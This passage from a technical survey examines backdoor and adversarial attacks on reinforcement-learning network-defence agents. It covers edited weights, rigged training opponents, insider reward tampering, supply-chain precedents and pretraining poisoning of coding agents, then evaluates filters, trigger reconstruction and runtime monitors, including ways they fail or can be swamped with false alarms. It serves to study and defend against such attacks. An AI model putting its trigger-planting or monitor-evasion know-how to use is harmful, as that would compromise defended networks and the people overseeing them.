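| Breakout | 100% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 40.0% |
| Qbert | 85.2% | 100% | 100% | 35.0% |
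| Space Invaders | 100% | 73.4% | 100% | 62.0% |
| Seaquest | 87.3% | 97.6% | 100% | – |
| Beam Rider | 94.4% | 75.6% | 100% | – |

The paper reports success rates above 99% in every game, but the thesis reports 40% or less for Breakout and Qbert. Neither explains the difference, so the paper's rates need independent replication.

The thesis also raises doubts about whether the edited file would go undetected. Vyas found that the basic edit was less effective in some games, including Breakout, and therefore disabled the altered weights whenever the trigger was absent. The clean scores were measured with those weights disabled. A weights file cannot switch its own weights on and off, so a real attacker would also need to control the program that runs the agent, or accept whatever damage the edit does to ordinary play.

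InfrectroRL nevertheless shows that safe training does not guarantee a safe release. It also got past two published backdoor defences, which the next section describes.

The thesis also simulates an attack on the memory of the machine that runs the agent. On some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row, an effect known as Rowhammer. Vyas simulated flips that make the computer fetch one block of weights in place of another. The attack succeeded on 68.7% of triggered steps in Pong, without changing the file on disk. Because the flips were simulated in software, this result is not evidence that an intruder could flip the right bits on a working machine.

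Vyas acknowledges testing the attacks only in Atari games and MiniGrid, a simple grid world, and not in network defence. Vyas expects them to transfer with minor changes, but Atari may be an easy test. Repeating almost any action in those games does harm, for instance by driving the player into a corner, and the choice of target action made little difference. Vyas expects that choice to matter more in cyber defence, where some actions are much more important than others.

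### A training partner that rewards mistakes

Some teams train an agent against other learned agents that they download from outside sources. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) shows that a rigged opponent can plant a backdoor in the victim just by making legal moves during training. The opponent cannot read or change the victim's observations, rewards or weights.

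The opponent normally tries to win. Now and then it makes a fixed sequence of moves, which serves as the trigger, and a separately trained detector infers the victim's next actions from changes in the opponent's own observations. If these are the actions the attacker wants, the opponent loses on purpose until it has given away a set amount of reward, then goes back to trying to win. The victim's ordinary learning algorithm reinforces the target actions after the trigger because they led to higher rewards.

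The attacker trains the losing behaviour in advance, without knowing the victim's policy. Liu and colleagues look for an opponent policy that gives the other player as much reward as possible, even when the other player is doing badly:

$$\pi_{\text{lose}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R'_{k}\right]$$

Here $\pi'$ is a stand-in for the victim and $R'$ is the stand-in's reward. Training alternates between an opponent that learns to lose and a stand-in that learns to avoid winning. An opponent that can lose even to this stand-in should be able to lose to any victim.

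With triggers in 3% of the training data, the attack reached a peak success rate above 90% and cut the victim's return by more than 80%. Anyone who knows the trigger sequence can then use it, including an intruder with no connection to the supplier. Liu and colleagues present the method mainly for two-player competitive games, so applying these results to a network defender is an extrapolation.

The scripted red agents in CAGE 2 do not respond to the defender in this way, but a team might replace them with a learned one. Suppose that agent scans three machines in a fixed order while it holds only its initial foothold. If the blue agent responds with Monitor, the red agent stops attacking and the defender loses no more points. Otherwise, the red agent keeps attacking and the defender keeps losing points.

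Two features of the contest would make this harder. Once the red agent has root on a server, it cannot give up that access, so the defender keeps losing a point per step even if the red agent holds back. Restore would end that loss for a one-point penalty, so it would remain the better choice. The blue agent must also take the target actions by chance before the red agent can reward them. If triggers take up 3% of 5 million steps and last one step each, a defender choosing at random from 145 actions would take a particular action after about 1,000 of the 150,000 triggers, and would complete a particular sequence of two actions only about seven times.

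The usual checks on training data would not reveal the attack, because the rewards are genuine, the recorded actions match the commands the simulator received, and recomputing the rewards gives the same numbers. A reviewer would have to study the opponent and ask why it sometimes stops pursuing its goal. Adding untampered opponents would make the trigger rarer but would not teach the victim that the target actions are harmful, unless those opponents happened to perform the trigger sequence. Training opponents in-house is safer.

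### The insider

An insider is a person with legitimate access to the training code, data or release process who misuses it. Most published attacks work around a lack of such access, so an insider has little need for them. Q-Incept had to rewrite tens of thousands of records to plant its CAGE 2 backdoor, whereas a developer could get a similar effect with a few lines in the reward function.

Suppose the developer changes the reward function to waive the penalties for compromised servers and for Impact whenever an intruder has scanned three particular machines. Restoring a server then loses the agent a point and appears to bring no benefit, so the agent learns not to do it in that situation. Every reward stays within the normal range, and recomputing the rewards would not reveal the change if the checker used the same altered function.

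A developer could also make less obvious changes. In the simulator, they could make one type of decoy stop every exploit, so that the agent learns to depend on a defence that often fails on the real network. Or they could lower the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9, so that the agent largely ignores disruptions far in the future, and describe the change as tuning. If either change were discovered, it would be hard to prove that it was malicious.

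Someone in the release process needs even less, because they can swap the approved weights for another file after testing. The deployed agent is then not the one that was tested. Vyas lists insiders at research laboratories and hosting platforms among the people who could tamper with a model this way.

Developers can also make such changes without knowing it. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a tampered version of the Claude Code extension, an AI programming tool, was available in the Cursor editor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. An Anthropic employee said that the versions on the company's official channels were unaffected. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) points out that AI coding tools inherit the privileges of the developers using them. An outsider who controls such a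 tool therefore has an insider's access, and any edits would appear under the developer's name.

### What happened to PyTorch and XZ Utils

Vyas and colleagues describe backdoors in reinforcement learning components as unexplored. The real-world precedents come from general software and model-sharing sites. They show that attackers can use the same routes, but none involved a defensive agent.

In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index of Python software. PyTorch used an internal package of the same name, and the installer gave priority to the public one. People who installed PyTorch's nightly test versions therefore received the attacker's code, which copied SSH keys (files used to log in to other machines) and configuration files to an outside server. The attacker had not broken into PyTorch's code or tricked anyone into approving a change,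 and later claimed the upload was security research. As Vyas recounts, PyTorch's maintainers removed the dependency and registered a harmless package under the same name.

The XZ Utils attack, discovered in March 2024, took much more patience. A contributor to this widely used compression library earned the project's trust over a long period, became a maintainer, and then hid a backdoor in the build process of versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The backdoor let an attacker bypass the login check of the remote-access program SSH and run code, but only on certain Linux distributions with particular settings. The affected versions had not spread widely when the backdoor was discovered.

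The XZ case is the closer parallel to TrojanentRL because in both, the malicious code sits in a part of the software that users rarely read and stays inactive until specific conditions are met. It is also the best evidence here that a trusted contributor may be the attacker.

Research on language-model coding agents extends the concern to trained models. Microsoft's *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), reports that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run malicious code on a user's machine. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) trained language models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The clean training did not remove the backdoor. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's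 command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present.

A CAGE 2 policy is too different from these models for the success rates to carry over, but the findings are a reason not to assume that fine-tuning a downloaded pretrained policy will make it safe.

### Safeguards and what gets past them

The main safeguards against these routes protect different stages. The table shows how far each would help:

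| Safeguard | Corrupted buffer | Edited weights | Rigged opponent | Insider's reward change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned and signed dependencies | Only if the tampering came after the team approved the library | Only if the team has a trusted original to check against | No | No |
| Build provenance | No, but it identifies affected agents | Yes, for edits after the recorded run | No | No, but it identifies the change |
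| Two-person review | Only if someone reads the library code | Unlikely | Unlikely | Often |
| Separated duties | No | Yes, if someone else controls the approved file | No | Sometimes |
| Independent retraining | Yes, with a different buffer | Yes | Yes, with a different opponent | Yes, with a separately written reward function |

Pinning means that a project accepts only one exact version of each dependency. The pin needs to include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, because an attacker may be able to offer different code under the same version number. Checking the hash would have blocked the false torchtriton package, but it would not have blocked XZ Utils 5.6.0 if the team had pinned that version before anyone discovered the backdoor. A digital signature has a similar limit. It confirms who released the file, and the XZ attacker was a maintainer of the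 project.

The installer also has to check that the code it installs matches the pinned version. Trent describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that AIR Security disclosed in September 2026, in which four AI coding tools requested the pinned version of a plugin but never made this check.

Build provenance is a signed record of the source code, dependencies and build system that produced a file. SLSA gives projects a common standard for creating and protecting such records. For a defensive agent, the record should also cover the simulator version, reward settings, random seeds, training opponents and any pretrained weights. The team could then detect InfrectroRL if the attacker edited the file after the recorded run, but not TrojanentRL, because the official run produced those weights. The record would still help the team find every other agent trained with TrojanentRL's compromised buffer.

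Two-person review requires a second developer to approve each change. It works best for short, readable changes with a clear purpose, such as a new condition in a reward function. It works badly for a large library update and hardly at all for model weights. Reviewers should treat the discount factor, the choice of red agents and the evaluation settings as code, because each can change what the agent learns or which failures a test reveals. Two developers who collude can bypass the rule, and so can one developer if an emergency process lets them skip review.

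Separating duties limits what any one person can do. The developer who writes the reward function should not write the program that scores the finished agent, and neither that developer nor whoever writes the scoring program should be able to replace the approved weights. An independent scoring program that calculates penalties from the contest rules would count the losses that the altered reward function left out, provided the test includes the three scans. The person who approves the release can record the hash of the tested file, and the deployment system can reject any other file. Separating duties does not protect against a supplier whose component everyone on the team uses.

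Independent retraining is the strongest of these safeguards because it does not require anyone to find the malicious code. A second team trains a new agent with its own reward function and opponents, and a different implementation of PPO. This is practical for a policy as small as the CAGE 2 winner's.

Comparing the two agents is harder than training the second one. Different weights aren't evidence of tampering, because even untampered training runs start from different random numbers and end with different weights. Scores are also weak evidence, since they varied widely between runs in the Q-Incept experiment. The teams can run both agents on the same observations and investigate where their actions differ, but two sound policies may disagree often, and a backdoored policy may act like a sound one until its trigger appears. If the organisation trusts the second toolchain more than the first,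 it can skip the comparison and deploy the second agent.

An exact rerun instead checks for tampering during or after the original run. The team repeats the recorded run with the same code, seeds and type of hardware, after removing any sources of randomness it cannot control. The result should match the released weights bit for bit, so a mismatch points to tampering. A match does not show that the shared code is safe, because a malicious buffer would poison both runs in the same way.

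The simulator is the hardest part to replace. Several public implementations of PPO exist, but building a second simulator of the same network is a large project, and differences between the two simulators would change the agent's behaviour even if nobody had tampered with either. If someone has planted a backdoor in CybORG, two teams that both download it will get the same backdoor, however carefully they separate the rest of their work.

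## Checking a trained agent for hidden triggers

After training an agent or buying one from a supplier, a team usually tests it against simulated intruders. These tests can reveal a weak agent, but they cannot rule out a backdoor.

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoored policy as one that matches the best policy in every situation that arises in ordinary use and may do anything elsewhere. The two policies earn the same expected return without the trigger, so longer testing without it does not help to distinguish them. Real backdoored policies only approximate this match, but they can come close. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) trained a clean agent and a backdoored one in MiniGrid, and both succeeded in about 95% of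 1,000 episodes without the trigger.

A perfect test record puts an upper bound on how often an agent makes mistakes by chance. If it makes no serious mistake in 100,000 independent steps, a tester can be 95% confident that it makes fewer than about 3 per 100,000 under the same conditions. But an intruder who knows the trigger chooses when it appears, so the bound does not apply to mistakes the trigger causes.

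### Why testers cannot try every trigger

Testing every possible 52-bit CAGE observation at a million per second would take over 140 years. Random sampling finds short triggers much faster. A trigger that depends on 13 bits appears in about one random observation in 8,192, and one that depends on 30 bits in about one in a billion. Triggers can also span several steps. If two successive observations must each match 13 particular bits, a random pair matches about once in 67 million tries.

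The tester also has to recognise the agent's response as wrong. Most random combinations of bits describe a network that could not exist, so there is no correct action to compare with the agent's choice. Even in realistic situations, several actions may be reasonable.

Immediate rewards also don't always reveal the harm. In an example from Bharti and colleagues, the best policy receives a reward of 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step. The trigger makes the agent take a reward of 1 immediately and receive nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the agent's return falls from 99 to 1, even though its first reward is higher than normal.

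The published checks avoid an exhaustive search by making assumptions about the trigger or about how the backdoor affects the agent.

### Removing what clean data does not contain

Bharti and colleagues' defence filters observations before they reach the agent. The defender needs a trusted environment in which to run the agent without the trigger, but does not need to retrain the agent or inspect its weights.

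The defender first collects clean observations and calculates the directions in which they vary most. The $d$ directions with the largest variance form the safe subspace. During deployment, the filter replaces each observation $o$ with

$$\hat o=\mu+U_dU_d^\top(o-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average clean observation and the columns of $U_d$ are the chosen directions. The filter removes everything outside the safe subspace, and the agent acts on the result, $\hat o$.

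Suppose an agent receives two packet counts that always rise and fall by the same amount. Once each count's average is subtracted, the clean observations lie along the line where both counts are equal. If a trigger adds 3 to one count and subtracts 3 from the other, the filter removes it completely. If it adds 3 to both, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The defence comes with a guarantee:

$$V^*-V_{\text{filtered}}\le \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i}+\varepsilon$$

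$V^*$ is the best possible return without an attack, and $V_{\text{filtered}}$ is the return of the filtered agent under attack. $L$ limits how sharply the agent's action probabilities change with its observation, $D$ is the number of inputs, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the clean data in each discarded direction. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the error from estimating the subspace with a limited sample. The guarantee holds with high probability if the sample is large enough. The required sample size grows with $1/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000.

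The limit can also be too loose to be useful. Bharti and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the return cannot exceed 100. The formula multiplies the square root of the discarded variance by 10,000. With $L=1$, the limit is below 100 only if the discarded variance is below 0.0001.

Above all, the guarantee requires the trigger to lie entirely outside the safe subspace. The trigger met this condition in Bharti and colleagues' test on the Atari game Boxing, where it used one of 32 memory values that was always zero in clean play. The filter should also remove the extra bit used as a trigger in the CAGE 2 backdoor experiment.

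Vyas and colleagues tested the filter in Breakout with a trigger made of normal values. They removed one tile from the wall in a way the game's rules would not allow. The filter had neutralised an earlier trigger, a white square added to the screen, but it did not improve the agent's score when the tile was missing. Changing the number of clean samples or the size of the subspace made little difference.

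In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to network defence, using recorded measurements from a mobile network. Their agent received eight measurements, such as bitrate and signal strength, for each of 20 steps, making 160 numbers in total. It chose between maintaining service and a harmful action. The researchers estimated the safe subspace from 2,048 clean observations and adapted four of the backdoor attacks described earlier.

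When they kept the triggers outside the safe subspace, the filter recovered all of the lost return. They then allowed the triggers to change the measurements freely and also tested an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reproduce clean observations:

| Attack | Share of trigger outside the safe subspace | Return recovered by the filter | Return recovered by the autoencoder |
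|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The autoencoder's results suggest that a filter can work on triggers made of ordinary measurements if it learns more complicated patterns than a flat subspace. But this agent had only two actions, one of them always harmful, whereas a CAGE 2 agent has 145 actions and the right choice depends on the situation.

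The experiment also showed that the filter depends on trustworthy clean data. When 10% of the observations used to estimate the subspace contained triggers, the filter's recovery against BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero. An operator should therefore not estimate the subspace from live traffic that an intruder may have influenced.

The filter would need little computation for a CAGE 2 defender. Vyas and colleagues reported that it took several days on Breakout, whose observations contain about 28,000 numbers. A CAGE 2 observation has only 52, so applying the matrix takes 2,704 multiplications per step. However, the filter would turn many of the 0s and 1s into fractions, which the agent never encountered in training, so its performance without a trigger would need testing again.

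### Reconstructing the trigger and retraining

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, try to find the trigger and remove the backdoor from the agent. They assume that the attacker planted it with false rewards, which also taught the agent's value network to expect a high return when the trigger is present. BIRD therefore searches for a change $\Delta$ to the observations that maximises the agent's own forecast:

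$$\max_\Delta\ \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid o+\Delta)\,Q(o+\Delta,a)\right]$$

The search favours small, compact changes because the triggers in earlier attacks were usually small patches of an image. This makes less sense for a CAGE observation, which lists the machines in an arbitrary order and where neighbouring bits need not be related.

BIRD then tests the reconstructed trigger on the agent in a clean environment. It calculates

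$$\varphi=\frac{\bar J(\pi,\Delta)-\bar J(\pi)}{J_{\max}}$$

where $\bar J(\pi)$ is the agent's average score, $\bar J(\pi,\Delta)$ is its score with the change added at every step, and $J_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference in that environment. A clean agent's score should stay about the same or improve, because the search found a change its value network associates with success. BIRD reports a backdoor if $\varphi$ is −0.9 or lower.

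That threshold suits agents that play almost perfectly. Suppose a mediocre network defender scores −50 normally and −650 with the reconstructed trigger, in an environment where the largest possible difference in score is 1,000. Then $\varphi=-0.6$, and BIRD would not report a backdoor despite the 600-point loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that less capable agents need a different threshold.

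If BIRD finds a backdoor, it retrains the agent on observations that contain the reconstructed trigger, using the true rewards. Chen and colleagues found that simple retraining often taught the agent to ignore the reconstructed trigger but not the real one, and often worsened its performance when no trigger was present. They added terms to the training objective to preserve that performance. They also reset some neurons, because they hypothesized that both triggers activate many of the same ones.

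SHINE also reconstructs a trigger and retrains the agent. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *BehaviorGuard* that SHINE reconstructed triggers more accurately than BIRD but took much longer. In their Atari tests, the whole process, including 1,000 episodes of play, took 6.75 hours with SHINE and 1.32 hours with BIRD.

Vyas and colleagues tested both methods on agents backdoored by TrojDRL, which poisons training, and InfrectroRL, which edits the finished weights. The average scores after each defence were:

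| Defence | Attack | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330 | 545 |
| SHINE | InfrectroRL | −20.4 | 5.0 | 190 |
| BIRD | TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275 | 548 |
| BIRD | InfrectroRL | −19.9 | 16.9 | 263.5 |

Pong scores range from −21 to 21, so SHINE restored the TrojDRL agent almost completely and left the InfrectroRL agent losing nearly every point. The people who designed InfrectroRL ran these tests, so independent researchers should repeat them. The scores do not show whether either method detected the backdoor before failing to remove it, and detection alone would be enough for a buyer who can reject a suspicious agent.

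Yu and colleagues tested BIRD and SHINE against an attack that, like Q-Incept, keeps false rewards within their normal range. BIRD reached 0.64 and SHINE 0.72 on a scale where 0 is the score under attack without a defence and 1 is the clean score. Against ordinary attacks, BIRD reached 0.88 and SHINE 1.07.

A CAGE 2 team could meet most of BIRD's practical requirements, since PPO trains a value network and CybORG is public. However, a supplier might deliver the policy without the value network, and a tampered simulator would not provide the clean environment BIRD needs. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) uses reinforcement learning to search for triggers in competitive games, where the trigger is an opponent's actions. The method could be relevant to agents trained against outside opponents, although according to the paper it is sensitive to attackers who adapt to it.

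### Monitoring the agent while it runs

A defender can monitor how the agent reacts to each observation instead of looking for a trigger in advance. In 2024 experiments, Vyas and colleagues monitored the activations, or outputs, of neurons in the policy network. Vyas later named the approach Neural Watchdog.

In their version of MiniGrid, the agent had to find a gap in a river of lava. The trigger was a cross of lava squares, which made the backdoored agent walk into the lava. The researchers recorded the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes to set a normal range for each. The detector counted activations outside these ranges and flagged an episode if the count exceeded a threshold.

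The best detector flagged 92% of triggered episodes and 3% of clean ones when the ranges left out the lowest and highest 2% of clean values. The highest area under the curve (AUC) was 0.98. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen triggered episode a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The defender needs access to the network's activations and a supply of clean episodes, but no examples of the trigger. However, the researchers tested 80 thresholds for each of nine sets of ranges and used triggered episodes to identify the best combination. A defender without such episodes could not test the settings this way and might do worse. The detector also classified whole episodes, so its warning could come after the damage.

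The CAGE 2 winner's largest network has 64 hidden units, so monitoring all of them would take little compute. But Vyas left tests in network defence to future work. A new type of intrusion may also produce unusual activations, so the detector, like any monitor for unfamiliar inputs, could raise false alarms when the defender is most needed.

BehaviorGuard, the method introduced by Yu and colleagues, monitors the probabilities the agent assigns to its actions. At each step $t$, it calculates a drift score:

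$$B_t=\frac12\sum_k\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Here $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of action $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its average and standard deviation in clean runs. If the score stays above the 95th percentile of clean scores for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing half of the agent's actions, chosen at random, with the most common action at the same point in clean runs.

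Yu and colleagues' method achieved AUC values above 0.90 in Atari games and fully recovered the lost score in the test with restricted rewards. It took 35 minutes, including calibration, compared with 6.75 hours for SHINE. Yu and colleagues have not tested it against attackers who know how it works, and they note that it may need recalibrating when the environment or the policy changes.

Network defence would be a harder setting. Suppose an agent restores a particular server with near certainty on 1% of clean steps and almost never otherwise. The average probability is then 0.01 and the standard deviation about 0.1, so a justified decision to restore the server adds about 49 to the drift score. The replacement actions also suit network defence poorly, because the most common action at step 37 of past episodes may have nothing to do with the intruder now on the network. Five successful Impacts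 in CAGE 2 would already have reduced the defender's score by 50 points.

Yu and colleagues also report that backdoored agents show traces of drift even without the trigger, which could help testers detect them before deployment. The tester would need a trusted agent for comparison. Two agents trained without a backdoor can assign different probabilities to the same actions, so a difference would justify investigation but not prove a backdoor.

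### How many alarms an operator would receive

A monitor that checks 100,000 decisions a day with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. If each takes an analyst five minutes to review, the day's false alarms would take about 83 hours, or more than ten full-time shifts. Uddin and colleagues set their detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of clean data, which by design gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

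If an intruder activates a backdoor on ten of those decisions and the monitor catches nine, only nine of about 1,009 alarms are genuine, or one in 112. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. The AUC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how rare triggers are.

Judging longer periods reduces the number of alarms. If the operator divides the 100,000 decisions into 1,000 periods of 100 steps, a 3% false-alarm rate per period gives 30 false alarms a day, but each warning can be delayed by up to 100 steps.

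BehaviorGuard instead waits for several alarms in a row. Its 95th-percentile threshold would produce about 5,000 single-step false alarms a day. If these were independent, a run of five would start on about one step in 3.2 million, or roughly once a month. In practice, false alarms cluster, because a backup or software update can make the readings unusual for many consecutive steps. Operators should measure the alarm rate over several weeks of clean operation, including maintenance and ordinary faults, before letting a monitor control the agent.

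### Responding to an alarm

Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a person when the detector finds something abnormal. That works if alarms are rare, but not if there are 1,000 a day. An intruder who learns to cause false alarms could also use them to take the defensive agent out of service.

A more practical first response is to compare the agent's choice with the choice of a simple rule or a separately trained agent. If the two agree, the system can record the alarm for later review. If the agent selects no action while a trusted sensor reports root access on a server, the system can apply the rule and alert an analyst. The fallback must be able to act itself, because blocking the agent's commands does not help when a backdoor makes the agent ignore an intruder.

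When an alarm goes off, the system should save the observation, the recent history, the action probabilities and the hash of the weights file. An analyst can then replay the observation on an isolated copy of the agent, changing one bit at a time, which takes 52 trials for a 52-bit observation. If the trigger is an exact combination of three bits, changing any one of them should restore the normal action. The analyst's search is therefore much smaller than the one testers face before deployment.

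An unpoisoned agent may also change its action when a bit reporting an exploit changes from 1 to 0, so the analyst should look for a response that makes no defensive sense, such as ignoring a compromised server only when three unrelated user machines have been scanned. To test for a trigger that spans several steps, the analyst has to replay the whole sequence and, if the agent remembers earlier observations, restore its memory too.

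### When to rebuild the agent

BIRD and the filter from Bharti and colleagues are meant for users who lack the resources to train a replacement. That assumption is reasonable for a large policy bought from a supplier, but often not for a network defender with 6,372 weights. If a team has a trusted simulator, reward function and training library, it should normally replace a suspect agent by training a new one from new random weights, because a repaired agent may still respond to the original trigger or to another that nobody has found.

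The team first has to find out where the backdoor entered. If someone edited the weights after training, reinstalling a verified copy of the original file may be enough. If the backdoor came from a shared component such as the rollout buffer, the team has to replace that component before any retraining, including the retraining in BIRD or SHINE. If the team cannot identify the source, it should replace every component it cannot verify.

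Repair makes more sense when the operator cannot access the training process or needs protection while a replacement is trained. A filter or monitor can reduce the risk during that time, provided the operator has checked that it does not weaken the agent against ordinary intruders.

Before replacing the agent, the team should save its weights and the observations that caused the alarms. The team should then run the new agent on those observations. If it makes the same inexplicable choice, the two agents may share a compromised component, most likely the simulator.

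## Misleading a deployed agent through what it observes

An agent with no backdoor can still choose the wrong action if an intruder controls part of what it observes. The intruder works out which values most affect the agent's choice and changes the ones they can, keeping the altered observations to ones that real network activity could have produced. Some intruders do not need to falsify anything, because their ordinary actions produce observations that the agent handles badly.

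### A worked example

Suppose an agent decides whether to isolate a host from three readings, each between 0 and 1. The first, $a$, is the level of alerts from a network sensor. The second, $b$, is the rate of failed logins recorded by a login server. The third, $c$, is the share of unfamiliar programs that the host itself reports. The agent isolates the host whenever its preference $p$ is positive:

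$$p = 0.8a + 0.5b + 0.4c - 1$$

With $a=1$, $b=0.6$ and $c=0.5$, the preference is 0.3, so the agent isolates the host.

An attacker who could lower all three readings by the same amount would reduce the preference by 1.7 times that amount. Lowering them by 0.18 is enough to make the agent leave the host connected, because the readings become 0.82, 0.42 and 0.32 and the preference falls to −0.006.

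An intruder with root on the host controls only $c$. To change the decision, $c$ would have to fall by more than 0.75, but it starts at 0.5 and a share cannot be negative. Even if the host reports no unfamiliar programs, the preference is still 0.1.

The protection disappears if the intruder also takes over the login server. With $b$ and $c$ both at 0, the preference is −0.2. A more cautious intruder could lower each by 0.34, to plausible readings of 0.26 and 0.16, and still change the decision. This agent's safety therefore depends on how many of its sources the intruder has reached.

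### The gradient-sign method

In a neural network, the influence of each reading changes with the observation, so an attacker has to calculate it afresh each time. Meijer (2024), in *The Art of Digital Deception*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, traces the technique to research on classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Their attack needed many small calculations per image. Goodfellow and colleagues then proposed the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one:

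$$\tilde o = o + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_o L(o,a^*)\bigr), \qquad L(o,a^*) = -\log \pi(a^*\mid o)$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the agent prefers, and the loss $L$ rises as that action becomes less likely. The gradient $\nabla_o L$ shows how each reading affects the loss. The attacker uses only its sign to decide whether to raise or lower each reading, and moves every reading by the same amount $\epsilon$. In the worked example, the method lowers all three readings.

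Small changes work well on images because an image contains so many inputs. A Breakout observation contains about 28,000 numbers. If each had a weight of 0.01, moving every number by 0.001 would shift the agent's preference by 0.28. With only 52 such inputs, the attacker would have to move each one by more than half of its range to cause the same shift.

A CAGE 2 observation is made up of bits, so an attacker can only use the gradient to guess which ones to flip. The guess may be wrong because the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and flipping a bit is a large one. An attacker who knows the policy and controls only a few machines can instead try every combination of those machines' bits.

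In 2017, Sandy Huang and colleagues applied the gradient-sign method to reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They altered the screen images that Atari agents received, and the agents' scores fell sharply even when a person could not see the changes.

### Attacking only at critical steps

Lin and colleagues, who objected to attacks that alter every observation, proposed attacking only when the agent strongly prefers one action, in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017). The attacker alters the observation if

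$$\max_a \pi(a\mid o) - \min_a \pi(a\mid o) > \beta$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold the attacker chooses. If an agent spreads its probability over several decoys and gives none more than 0.2, the gap is at most 0.2 and the attacker waits. If it gives Restore a probability of 0.96, the gap is close to 0.96 and the attacker strikes. In five Atari games, this did as much damage as attacking at every step, with about a quarter as many attacks.

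An agent's confidence in an action is only a rough guide to how much the choice matters. A CAGE 2 agent might be almost certain which decoy to set up first even though the order hardly matters. An attacker who can estimate action values would do better to look for steps where the wrong action lowers the expected return the most, as BadRL does when planting a backdoor.

A single false observation gains the intruder only one step. If the true readings return on the next step, the agent can still restore the server. That step helps most if the intruder already has root on the operational server, because they can use it to carry out one Impact, and the defender loses 10 points.

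### Practising on a substitute agent

A black-box attacker cannot calculate this gradient for the real agent, but can calculate it for a substitute, as Han and colleagues' attacker did for poisoning. An observation designed to mislead the substitute may also fool the real agent, which researchers call transfer. Sandy Huang and colleagues found that images altered to mislead one agent often worked on agents with different weights, and on agents trained by a different method, though usually less well.

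The worked example suggests why transfer is possible. The gradient-sign method uses only the direction of each change, so the substitute's weights need the right signs but not the right sizes. An attacker using a substitute with weights of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 would still lower all three readings, and a shift of 0.18 would still fool the real agent. If the substitute had the wrong sign for $c$, the attacker would raise that reading instead. The same shift would then reduce the real agent's preference only to 0.138, and the attacker would need a shift of more than 0.33 to change the decision.

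Transfer could be less reliable against a CAGE 2 defender, because the substitute may learn a different but equally sound strategy.

### Intrusion detectors trained by reinforcement learning

Merzouk's doctoral thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (2024), tests white-box and transfer attacks on agents that label records of network traffic as benign or malicious. An agent earns +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. Merzouk varied the learning algorithm and the width and depth of the neural network, and compared how often the agents labelled malicious traffic benign before and after an attack. To test transfer, Merzouk took records altered to attack agents trained with one learning algorithm and used them against agents trained with another.

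These agents are much simpler than a network defender. The training program draws each record at random from a dataset, so the label an agent assigns has no effect on what it sees next. A mistake loses the agent one reward, whereas a defender that misses an intruder may leave the network in a worse state for the rest of the episode. Merzouk's experiments are good evidence about how to mislead a traffic classifier, but they cannot measure how the effects of a defender's early mistake grow.

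The thesis makes a second contribution that applies to both kinds of agent. Merzouk proposes four criteria for deciding whether an altered record is valid:

- Each value must lie in its possible range, which rules out a negative packet count.
- A yes-or-no value must be 0 or 1, not 0.3.
- A record must belong to one category where only one is possible, so it cannot use both TCP and UDP as its transport protocol.
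- Related values must agree with one another, so a connection that carried no packets cannot have transferred any data.

In the worked example, the first criterion protects the agent from an intruder who controls only $c$. A record that meets all four criteria may still describe traffic that no longer carries out the intrusion.

The same reasoning applies to attacks on a CAGE 2 agent. The two activity bits for each machine encode only three levels, as Meijer explains, so one of their four patterns never occurs. Combining these three levels with the four levels of access gives each machine 12 valid patterns. An attacker who controls the reports of three machines can choose from $12^3 = 1{,}728$ valid observations, rather than $16^3 = 4{,}096$.

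### Opponents whose legal moves mislead the agent

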